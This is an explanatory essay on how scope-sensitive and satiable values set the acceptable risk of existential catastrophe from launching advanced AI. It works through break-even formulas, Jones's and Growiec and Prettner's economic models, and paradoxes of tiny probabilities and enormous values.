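# How scope-sensitive and satiable values judge the risks of building advanced AI

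## What are scope-sensitive and satiable values?

A scope-sensitive value keeps growing roughly in proportion to the amount of good achieved, even at cosmic scale. A modest amount of resources satisfies a satiable value almost fully, and more resources add very little. Both terms apply to people's values and to moral theories. The difference matters for the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to exceed human abilities and reshape who holds power and resources. That period could bring enormous gains but could also end in disaster, and people who value the gains differently will disagree about how much risk is worth taking for them.

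Suppose humanity could flip a fair coin. Heads doubles everything it has, and tails destroys everything, people included. Ada wants there to be as many good lives as possible, and she counts twice as many lives as twice as good. She would gain as much from heads as she would lose from tails, so she is indifferent, and a small bonus for heads would persuade her to flip. Ben wants people to live securely and well, and he thinks a world with roughly today's resources is enough to achieve most of that. He refuses to flip because he would risk losing everything he values for little gain, and he would still refuse if heads multiplied humanity's resources by a thousand.

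The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls values like Ada's insatiable and values like Ben's resource-satiable. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) illustrate the difference with rough numbers. They imagine dividing the wealth of a technologically advanced future so that humans get 0.01 percent and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with stronger interests at stake than any human has, get 99.99 percent. A total utilitarian, who adds up well-being wherever it occurs, would find this about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, the same division may be more than 90 percent as desirable as giving humans everything.

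How soon human wants run out is debatable, though. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier paper by the same pair, objects that the 90 percent figure comes without a full argument. The figure presumably rests on diminishing returns, where each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The post also cites Bostrom's earlier suggestion that an advanced civilisation might invent new, resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high well-being. If it did, some people whose wants look satiable with today's technology would have use for far more resources.

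### Value as a function of resources

R is civilisation's resources, with today's level set at 1, and V is the value a person places on having them. Ada's value is linear: V = R. A simple formula for Ben is V = 9R/(9R + 1), which is 0 when nothing is left, 0.9 today, and always below 1, however large R becomes. Ben therefore has a bounded utility, a measure of value with a ceiling.

A logarithmic value lies between these two. Every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so going from 1 to 2 units is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, but the total has no upper limit.

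| Resources (today = 1) | Linear | Logarithmic (in doublings) | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | falls without limit | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10 | 0.9999 |
| 10³³ | 10³³ | about 110 | just under 1 |

The units differ from column to column, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

Economists often describe such curves with a single number, the risk-aversion coefficient γ, which measures how fast returns diminish. In the standard formula, V = R^(1−γ)/(1−γ), a γ of 0 gives a straight line. At γ = 1 the logarithm replaces the formula, and any γ above 1 gives a utility that is bounded above. Ben's curve levels off at high R in the same way as a curve with γ = 2. When γ is 1 or more, value falls towards minus infinity as resources approach zero, so anyone who uses the standard formula to judge extinction has to decide separately how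 bad extinction is.

Ben's value is satiable because it has a ceiling and he believes the present is already close to it. If the 9 in his formula were 0.01, today's world would score about 0.01 out of a possible 1, and a world with double the resources would score about 0.02. A person with that value would judge the coin flip almost exactly as Ada does, because the ceiling would be so far away.

Decision theorists compare gambles by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10 percent chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of 5 lives, which beats saving 4 for certain. A risk-neutral person ranks gambles by expected value alone, however widely the outcomes vary. The coin flip has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for Ada, which is what she already has. For Ben it is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.475, which is less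 than the 0.90 he keeps by refusing. Each of them also has a break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which taking a gamble and declining it are equally good. For a gamble that could double what they have, Ada's break-even risk is 50 percent and Ben's is about 5 percent.

### How large the gain could be

Writers on the long-term future describe the possible gain as literally astronomical. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much a spacefaring civilisation could ever reach. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, a light signal leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, lie within that distance. Ord estimates that a civilisation on that scale would have 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of power available. Humanity currently controls about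 12 trillion watts, so the possible increase is a factor of roughly 3 × 10³³.

This is an upper limit. Spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, and below about 0.2 percent of light speed, travellers might never escape the Milky Way. The limit also assumes the standard cosmological model, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. These corrections change little for a linear value, because by Ord's figures the Milky Way alone shines with about 3 × 10²⁴ times the power humanity now controls, and the Sun with about 30 trillion times. Ben's value, however, can rise by at most a tenth of its full range, and the Sun would supply almost all of that increase.

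Resources count only when they are turned into something good, and any one person may have little use for a second star. Total utilitarians answer that more resources can support more people, so the total value across all lives can keep rising in proportion to resources even if each life has diminishing returns. Whether to count those extra lives is one of several separate questions that people easily confuse with the shape of the curve.

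### Four ideas that are easy to confuse with it

**Attitudes to chance.** Few people would stake their lives on a coin that doubles their remaining lifespan if it lands heads and kills them if it lands tails. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) adds that they may still refuse with a bonus of $10,000 or an extra year of life. One explanation is that later years are worth less to them than earlier ones. Bostrom models this with a γ of 0.26, which he gives as a typical figure from health economics, and remarks that such preferences can also be viewed as a form of risk aversion. This kind of risk aversion differs from a dislike of chance itself. Ben, for example, turned down the first coin flip while ranking gambles strictly by average value. By contrast, the head of a relief agency might value every life equally but prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 60 percent chance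 of saving 200, which would save 120 on average. Her value is linear in lives, so her reluctance comes from the uncertainty itself, for which decision theorists have separate theories.

**Scope insensitivity** is psychologists' term for a bias in which people's concern barely rises with the number of victims, even where they would agree that the number matters. A LessWrong thread, *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity*, quotes a comparison that Wei Dai made in 2009. People would typically pay far less than 100 times as much to see a film 100 times as to see it once, and the same is true of saving 100 strangers rather than one. We call this boredom for the film but scope insensitivity for the strangers. The viewer gets less from the hundredth showing, whereas the hundredth stranger has as much to lose as the first. Someone who pays the same for one stranger as for 100, and on noticing it wishes she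 had given more, has a scope-sensitive value and a biased habit. The thread also discusses whether we value saving lives apart from the good feeling it gives us. A donor who wants only the feeling could make the same payments, but they would match what she wants and her value would be satiable, so payments alone don't show which kind of value a donor has.

**Discounting the future.** Bostrom separates practical reasons for discounting, such as the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, from pure time preference, which is caring less about something because it comes later. Someone with pure time preference could value good lives in proportion to their number and still care almost nothing about a cosmic future. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, whatever happens 10,000 years from now gets about 10⁴³ times less weight. Even if a civilisation commanded all the power in Ord's estimate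 by then, a year of its existence would count for less than a billionth of a year of today's civilisation. Reaching that much power would take far longer, since Ord calculates that travellers moving at the speed of light would need 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies. Ben might have no time preference. He can care about people in the year 12,000 as much as about his neighbours, and want only that they all live decently.

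**Whose lives count.** On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. On an impersonal view, possible future people and their welfare count too. A person-affecting view can still be scope-sensitive, as it is in Bostrom's simplest model, which assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. The model leaves out the unborn and is linear in years of life, so it counts the longer life as worth 35 times the shorter one. Even the curve with γ = 0.26, taken by itself, would make the longer life worth about 14 times as much. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct,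 or that he endorses it all things considered. An impersonal view can also be combined with satiable values. Someone can think extinction terrible because of all the generations it would prevent, and also think that ten billion flourishing people are nearly as good as ten trillion.

### Gambles in the AI transition

The AI transition involves several separate choices in which someone accepts a greater chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for the sake of something better.

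A developer that launches a superintelligent system before safety researchers have finished their work brings the benefits forward but accepts a higher chance that the system destroys or disempowers people. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the launch of artificial general intelligence as a "gamble for humanity" and calls the one-off danger of launching "transition risk". Waiting carries background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe that continues while nobody deploys advanced AI. Bostrom gives background risk great weight, noting that about 170,000 people die every day. He rejects the common comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and compares it instead with heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would die of the disease without it.

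Launching advanced AI differs in two ways from the coin flip that Ada and Ben considered. First, they could keep what they had by refusing, whereas people who decline to launch still face background risk. Second, Ada and Ben had only one chance to play, whereas a society that holds off this year may be able to launch next year, perhaps at better odds if safety research has advanced.

Racing is a different kind of gamble, in which a company or state moves faster or takes less care to reach advanced AI before a rival does. It accepts a higher risk of an accident to lower the chance that the rival gets there first. It hopes to gain a say in who holds power and resources afterwards, so the value of winning depends on how bad the rival's victory would be.

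Humanity could also survive the transition and then commit entirely to one plan for the future. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, particularly choices that might remove the will to reverse them. Early commitment secures the plan if it is right, but if it is wrong, most of what was possible could be lost without anyone dying.

Ada and Ben could disagree about whether such a loss is a catastrophe. If ten billion people lived well on Earth for as long as the Sun allowed, but rules forbade anyone from ever settling space, this would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, because nearly all of humanity's potential would be lost. Ada would agree, because compared with what she hoped for, the outcome is barely distinguishable from extinction. Ben would think that things had gone about as well as they could. A single estimate of the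 risk of existential catastrophe from AI can therefore include both outcomes that Ben dreads and outcomes that he would gladly accept.

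## How much risk of catastrophe does each kind of value accept?

How much risk a person should accept for advanced AI depends on how good they think the world would be without it, how good it would be if a launch succeeded, and how bad a catastrophe would be. In the simplest version of the choice, humanity either launches now or never launches, and a catastrophe has a value of zero. This version leaves out the option of launching later, which can make it wise to wait even when launching now is better than never launching.

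### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability that launching ends in catastrophe. Launching then has an expected value of (1 − p) × V(success), and never launching has the value V(present). The two are equal when p reaches the break-even risk, p*:

p* = 1 − V(present) / V(success)

If the present is three-quarters as good as success, for example, p* is 25 percent. V(present) is the value of everything that would follow if nobody launched, so someone who expects the world to grow steadily richer without advanced AI should set it higher, which lowers p*. Expecting a nuclear war or a pandemic to ruin the world anyway should have the opposite effect.

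Suppose success would multiply humanity's resources by a billion, and without a launch they would stay as they are. Ada, who values resources in proportion to their amount, has a p* of 1 − 1/1,000,000,000, or 99.9999999 percent. She would launch even if humanity had only one chance in a million of surviving.

Ben's formula is equivalent to V = x/(x + k) with k = 1/9, where x is resources and k is the amount that takes a person halfway to the ceiling. Success would take him from 90 percent of the ceiling almost to 100, so his p* is about 10 percent. Cleo's value has a ceiling too, but she thinks a good world needs far more than humanity has now. Her k is 9, so today's world gives her 10 percent of the ceiling and her p* is about 90 percent. When success is very large, the break-even risk for such a value is the share of the ceiling that today's world lacks.

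| Value | Today's share of the ceiling | p* if success doubles resources | p* if success multiplies them by 1,000 | p* if success multiplies them by a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: x | no ceiling | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999999% |
| Cleo: x/(x + 9) | 10% | 45% | 89.9% | 90% |
| Ben: x/(x + 1/9) | 90% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Cleo's value has the same form as Ben's, but she would agree with Ada about most launches. She and Ada would disagree later, if humanity had already secured a thousandfold gain. Cleo would risk it for a billionfold gain only if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.9 percent, while Ada would accept a chance of up to 99.9999 percent.

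A catastrophe need not be worth zero. The general formula divides the gain from success by the whole distance between success and catastrophe:

p* = (V(success) − V(present)) / (V(success) − V(catastrophe))

Suppose a catastrophe would leave people alive in lasting misery, and Ben and Cleo both rate it at −1, as far below zero as their ceiling is above it. Ben's break-even risk then falls from 10 to 5 percent, and Cleo's from 90 to 45 percent. If they rated it at −9, Ben would accept only a 1 percent risk and Cleo 9 percent. Capping how good the world can be doesn't limit how bad it can be, so satiable values can become extremely cautious. Ada's break-even risk barely changes unless the misery is also on a cosmic scale. If catastrophe would bring as much suffering as success would bring good, her break-even risk would drop to 50 percent.

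Ben would accept more risk if the catastrophe were milder. If AI systems took control permanently but left people half as well off, by his values, as they could ever be, he would accept a 20 percent risk of that outcome. If people lived as well under AI rule as they do now, he would lose nothing by launching, so he would accept any probability of losing control.

### Jones's first model: how long to run a dangerous AI

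Ben's 90 percent is an assumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) estimates how close people are to their ceiling from what Americans will give up to avoid death. He imagines an AI that society can run for as many years as it likes. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a probability δ of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that the survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever.

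Should society run the AI for one more year? Doing so brings a probability δ of losing u(c), the utility that people get from consuming an amount c. It also brings g × c of extra consumption, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility. Society should therefore stop when δ × u(c) equals g × c × u′(c). Rearranged, the condition is:

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel. The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses a typical American estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

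Jones optimistically sets g at 10 percent, five times the American average of the past 150 years. With a δ of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the risk-aversion coefficient γ. Jones assigns death a utility of zero and adds a constant to the standard utility formula so that being alive today is better than being dead. He chooses the constant so that v is 6 today for every γ.

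With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57 percent.

| γ | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of running | Total risk of extinction |
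|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

A society with logarithmic utility thus accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if δ is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the best choice is never to switch the AI on. That holds for all three values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the one-in-three result is better evidence of how sharply the answer can change than of what risk anyone should accept. With linear utility and no added constant, v is 1 at every level of wealth. Ada would then never stop the AI at either level of danger, and humanity's chance of survival would fall towards zero as the AI kept running.

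These totals show where society would stop if it could stop at any time. The acceptable risk is higher for a take-it-or-leave-it offer. By the break-even formula, someone with logarithmic utility would accept up to a 40 percent risk for the whole 55-fold gain, because utility would rise from 6 to 10.

Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to gamble, since extra consumption benefits them more. On his curve with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. That person would want to run the AI at a risk of 2 percent a year, but the average American would refuse. People with the same utility curve can therefore disagree about AI because they consume different amounts.

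### Jones's second model: a single launch

Jones's second model is closer to the choice between launching and never launching. Society faces one immediate risk of extinction, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI). This is the break-even formula, except that U is the discounted welfare of everyone, present and future, instead of a single value for each outcome. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or, in what Jones calls a singularity, becomes infinite immediately. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200.

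| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1.

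Utility with γ = 2 has a ceiling of 7 on Jones's scale, and today's average American is at 6, one-seventh below the maximum. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually supply much of what is missing. With Jones's discounting, that halves the benefit of getting everything at once, which gives the 7.1 percent risk in the table. With γ = 3, only one-thirteenth is missing and ordinary growth leaves a third of the benefit, which gives 2.6 percent. In effect, Jones's calibration treats the average American as someone like Ben. Infinite wealth is worth only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth because both lead to nearly the same ceiling.

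### Longer lives change the answer

When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 and γ = 3 rises to between 26 and 31 percent. Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are measured in the same units, so fewer deaths from disease can offset more deaths from AI without diminishing marginal utility reducing the benefit.

The jump is this large because of how Jones discounts the future. He gives each year about 2 percent less weight than the one before, and 1 percentage point of that reflects the yearly death rate. Halving the death rate therefore lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent. A constant stream of welfare is worth one year's welfare divided by the discount rate, so its value rises from 50 to about 67 years' worth. That gain justifies a 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, risk of catastrophe even if nobody becomes richer.

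Jones's social welfare is therefore satiable in consumption but linear in years of life. Bostrom's figure of 97 percent for people now alive depends on the same linearity, with much longer lives at stake. Ben could accept everything Jones assumes about consumption and still refuse the 25 percent risk if he thought a second century of life would add little to a good first one.

Giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk in some cases and lowers it in others. Jones lowers the discount rate, before adding the death rate, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which makes the total rate without AI 0.55 percent. If AI brings a singularity but does not change the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent for γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent for γ = 3. This risk approaches zero as the total rate does, because early extinction would forfeit an almost endless future that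 ordinary growth would have made nearly as good as a singularity would.

If AI halves deaths as well, the acceptable risk rises to about 91 percent for both. The total rate with AI is then 0.05 percent, one-eleventh of the rate without it, which makes the future worth about 11 times as much. Part of this increase comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. To show that this growth does not matter, he gives a second example in which a fixed number of people are born each year, their lives double in length, and nobody discounts the future. That example supports a risk of up to 50 percent, which confirms that longer lives can justify large risks. But the gap between 50 and 91 percent suggests that the higher figure depends a good deal on population growth.

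*American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), still give 33 percent for logarithmic utility, and about 25 percent for γ = 3 when AI halves deaths. For γ = 2 or 3 without longer lives, they give "2% or less", slightly below most of the figures in the 2023 tables.

Someone can accept a risk and still be willing to pay a great deal to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same $10 million value of life to a 1 percent risk of death. Avoiding that risk is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. The slides spread this sum over two decades, which comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year. The calculation counts only people now alive and ignores how well the spending would work.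 When Jones includes effectiveness and uses deliberately low assumptions, he still finds that spending 1.8 percent of income is justified.

### Ordinary growth and extra people

Jones's first model, unlike his second, assumes that the economy would not grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added 2 percent growth without AI and let the danger build up over time instead of striking at once. For nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, the optimal time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction fell from about 31 to 14 percent. The change mattered much less when AI brought 30 percent growth, because 2 percent growth afterwards is small by comparison. Much of the one-in-three result therefore comes from assuming that the economy would stagnate without AI.

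Houlden also used the model to study a six-month pause that would lower the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause increased welfare only when returns diminished slowly and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by a tenth. In 2025 he reported an error in a separate calculation of the ideal pause length. Correcting the code revealed some worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

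Population growth can offset risk just as longer lives can. Houlden shows that if AI makes the population grow at a rate n each year, society should act as if the yearly risk were δ − n instead of δ. With γ = 2, 10 percent economic growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, population growth of half a percent a year would lengthen the best running time from 4.5 to 11 years and raise the total risk from 4 to about 10 percent. If n were as large as δ, society would never have a reason to stop. So even when each person's utility is bounded, the sum across people can behave like Ada's value.

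harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tried giving the number of people diminishing returns as well. A singularity that raised population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year would justify a 52 percent risk if welfare rose in proportion to population. It would justify 36 percent if welfare rose with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent if returns to population diminished even faster. The 36 percent figure deserves little weight. harsimony sets the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the people alive at the moment of launch count for nothing. The 8 percent figure uses today's population, and it shows how cautious a value can be when it is satiable in both comfort and numbers.

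### Why another model accepts far less risk

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025), uses the same family of utility curves but finds much lower limits on acceptable risk. It considers an AI that can do every job better than people can, and compares growth of about 30 percent a year with that AI to 1.75 percent without it, discounting the future at 3 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would tolerate a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction. With γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent (the paper's text gives 0.0028 percent, but its table of results and the underlying formula give the larger figure). With γ = 2, it is about 0.001 percent.

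The curve alone cannot explain such caution, because Jones's formula with γ = 1.5 gives an acceptable risk of about 17 percent for a singularity, some 60 times as much. The difference comes from how close the present is to the ceiling in each model. Jones bases the value of life on the price people put on their own lives. Growiec and Prettner set it to zero at a minimum level of subsistence, and their results correspond to a present in which people consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 2, this puts today's world at 99.998 percent of the ceiling, compared with about 86 percent in Jones's model. With γ = 1.5, their assumptions would make a year of life worth roughly 430 years of consumption. Americans' actual choices imply about six, so the tiny risk limits are hard to reconcile with how people trade money against danger to themselves.

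Personal choices may be a poor guide to extinction, though. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same danger in both cases. He grants that many people would consider the first much worse, which could justify lower limits. Growiec and Prettner suggest it is worse because humanity can survive the deaths of individuals by having children, but nothing makes up for the loss of everyone at once. People may therefore sensibly take chances with their own lives that they would not take with the species. This supports a limit below Jones's but doesn't show that it should be 60 times lower.

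Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that is certain but delayed, since an AI might serve people well for years before its goals drift away from theirs. At the same growth and discount rates, a planner with logarithmic utility would choose the AI if extinction came no sooner than 42 years after it took over. A planner with γ = 1.5 would require at least 196 years. More patient planners would require much longer delays. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the minimum rises to about 267 years with logarithmic utility and 3,567 years with γ = 1.5.

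### Where would the ceiling lie?

Jones's ceiling is a limit on how much one person can gain from consumption. Someone's moral view might include a different ceiling, on how good the world as a whole can be, and economists cannot estimate that from wages or insurance premiums. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that anyone who believes in such a ceiling probably does so because of common-sense intuition, which would make the ceiling very low by cosmic standards. He thinks a society that was excellent by ordinary standards but confined to our solar system would already be more than halfway to it.

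If he is right, people in that society should never accept more than a 50 percent risk of losing everything in order to settle the rest of the universe. But his remark leaves open how good today's world is. Suppose two people with satiable values agree that the excellent society is worth 60 percent of the ceiling. One thinks the present is nine-tenths as good as that society, and would accept at most a 10 percent risk of losing everything to reach it. The other thinks the present is only half as good, perhaps because so many people are still poor or ill, and would accept up to 50 percent.

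Another reason to think value has a ceiling is that the usual axioms of expected-value reasoning seem to require one when they are extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. But the axioms don't determine how far that ceiling is above the present level of value.

An AI that sped up invention could also raise the ceiling, as well as bring people closer to it. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited wealth would buy a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because people have since invented medicines, foods and devices that no fortune could buy then. On Jones's scale with γ = 2, the present is worth 6 and the ceiling is 7, so a single immediate gamble for unlimited wealth is worth a risk of at most 14 percent if consumption would otherwise stay the same. If new inventions raised the ceiling to 12, the limit would be 50 percent.

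## Must someone who cares about scale take bets that will probably fail?

Ada accepts enormous risks because she values resources in proportion to their amount and ranks gambles by their average outcome. Someone could share her values but reject her rule for gambles, and would then have different break-even risks.

### Double or nothing

In an interview recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the game, humanity has a 51 percent chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing everything. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

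Each round multiplies the average outcome by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. But a single loss wipes out all earlier winnings, so humanity keeps anything only if it wins every round.

| Rounds | Average outcome (start = 1) | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.2 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ |

Ada would play ten rounds, and then ninety more. No number of rounds is best for her, because one more always raises the average. But if she never stops, she is certain to lose everything. Ben refuses the first round, as he refused the fair coin.

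Averages are a good guide when there are many separate bets. If a thousand Earths each played one round independently, there would be 1,020 afterwards, give or take a few dozen. But when one civilisation stakes everything on each round, no other bets offset a loss. Ada's rule treats the two situations alike because the average gain is 2 percent in both.

In the Conversations with Tyler transcript *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked him about the game, and he never answered with a plain yes. He objected that a second Earth might not double the value if it lay in the same universe, because people might have settled it eventually anyway, and he wondered how a player could know that the offer was genuine. Then he agreed to take the hypothetical as stated.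 Cowen asked whether repeated play would lead him into nonexistence. "Not necessarily," Bankman-Fried replied, since it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". A risk-neutral person should give that answer, but it doesn't address Cowen's question about the chance that anything would be left, which is about one in 840 after ten rounds.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

It is hard to reject this game and keep the rest of Ada's outlook. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) proves that any ranking of gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. On a reckless ranking, a large enough prize makes a gamble better than any certain good, however small the chance of winning. On a timid ranking, there is some gamble for which no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it. A non-transitive ranking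 puts A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

Their proof starts with a story about a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, her ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and she dies shortly afterwards.

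If each ticket is better than the one before, as it seemed to be, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first, which is a reckless conclusion. To avoid it, she has to refuse a trade at some point or deny that "better than" is transitive. She might refuse a particular trade but accept one with a smaller drop in probability or a larger prize. If she would accept some such offer at every stage, a long enough chain of offers still leads to arbitrarily poor odds. Refusing therefore avoids the reckless conclusion only if there is a stage at which she would accept no such offer, and a ranking with such a stage is timid.

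Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitive rankings to other writers. Ada and Ben cannot avoid the problem by ranking gambles non-transitively, because each of them ranks gambles by giving each one a single number, and any such ranking is transitive.

Suppose the devil offers the same trades with the world's resources, starting from today's level, and a losing ticket leaves nothing. Ada makes all 50,000 trades. Ben makes two and refuses the third, which leaves him with a 99.8 percent chance of a hundredfold gain. Cleo, whose ceiling is further away, makes four. Anyone who ranks gambles by average value is reckless if that value has no ceiling and timid if it has one. Logarithmic value has no ceiling, so someone who ranks gambles by its average is also reckless, as long as losing the bet leaves people where they are now. If the chance of winning is one in a million, the prize has to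 be more than a million doublings to beat one certain doubling, but some prize is always big enough.

Ada is reckless even when the prize isn't fanciful. She would give up the present for any chance better than one in 3 × 10³³ of reaching Ord's upper limit for a spacefaring civilisation.

### What a ceiling costs

Ben's two trades look sensible, but Beckstead and Thomas find cases in which timid choices are hard to defend. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would take someone almost to their ceiling, and they must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. This person prefers the first bet, because the extra happy years add almost nothing to the value and the second hour of misery outweighs them.

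Someone might accept this for a single life because even happy people get bored, but boredom is no reason to care less about the last person rescued. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a mechanism that has a 10 percent chance of operating and would then save 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000, except that in 1 percent of the cases where it operates, a fault limits it to 999. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if the fault occurs. If the mechanism operates, each change almost certainly multiplies the number saved by ten and at worst saves one person fewer. After a thousand changes, the mechanism has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if the fault occurs. A person whose ranking is timid about saving lives must at some point reject a change of this kind.

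If the total value of the universe has a ceiling, the value of helping people here also depends on what happens far away. If enough good things had already happened in other galaxies, the total would be near the ceiling, and lifting a billion people out of poverty would hardly raise it. Ben can avoid this by applying his ceiling only to what happens on Earth or to what people can still influence, but then he has to explain why he draws the boundary there.

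Someone who puts a ceiling on the value of all history may also take bets that will probably fail. In another of their examples, people living in a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but they cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide a terrible history. If the records are accurate, the world is so close to the ceiling that a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas if they are forged, a benefit can add more. That person may therefore prefer an action that helps a few people only if the records are forged to one that helps everyone only if they are accurate, even though forgery is unlikely.

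### What having no ceiling costs

The best-known difficulty for unbounded values is the St Petersburg gamble, which gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, and Ada would prefer the gamble to any finite amount. But every possible prize is finite, so she must think the gamble better than each of its own results, and would want to exchange whatever she won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble exists for every reckless ranking, including those that don't use averages.

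Infinite prizes cause more trouble than finite ones. If a tiny chance of a sufficiently long happy life is better than a century for certain, the same chance of an endless happy life must be better too. Evidence that a bet on a finite prize is less likely to pay off can persuade Ada to give it up, but she would give up a bet on an infinite prize only if its probability were exactly zero. Bankman-Fried said infinity was where his own framework became hard to think about, though he considered it relevant and did not want to dismiss it.

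Some philosophers propose ignoring very small probabilities. A simple cut-off fails, because anyone can divide one likely outcome into a trillion slightly different unlikely ones. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a more careful version, which ignores the very best and very worst ends of a gamble's range of outcomes except to break ties. This does little to limit the risks a person would take in the 51 percent game. With a cut-off at one in 100,000, someone who values Earths linearly and chooses the number of rounds in advance would choose 17, which leaves a chance of about one in 94,000 that anything survives. She would refuse an 18th round, however many Earths it offered, because the chance of survival would fall below the cut-off.

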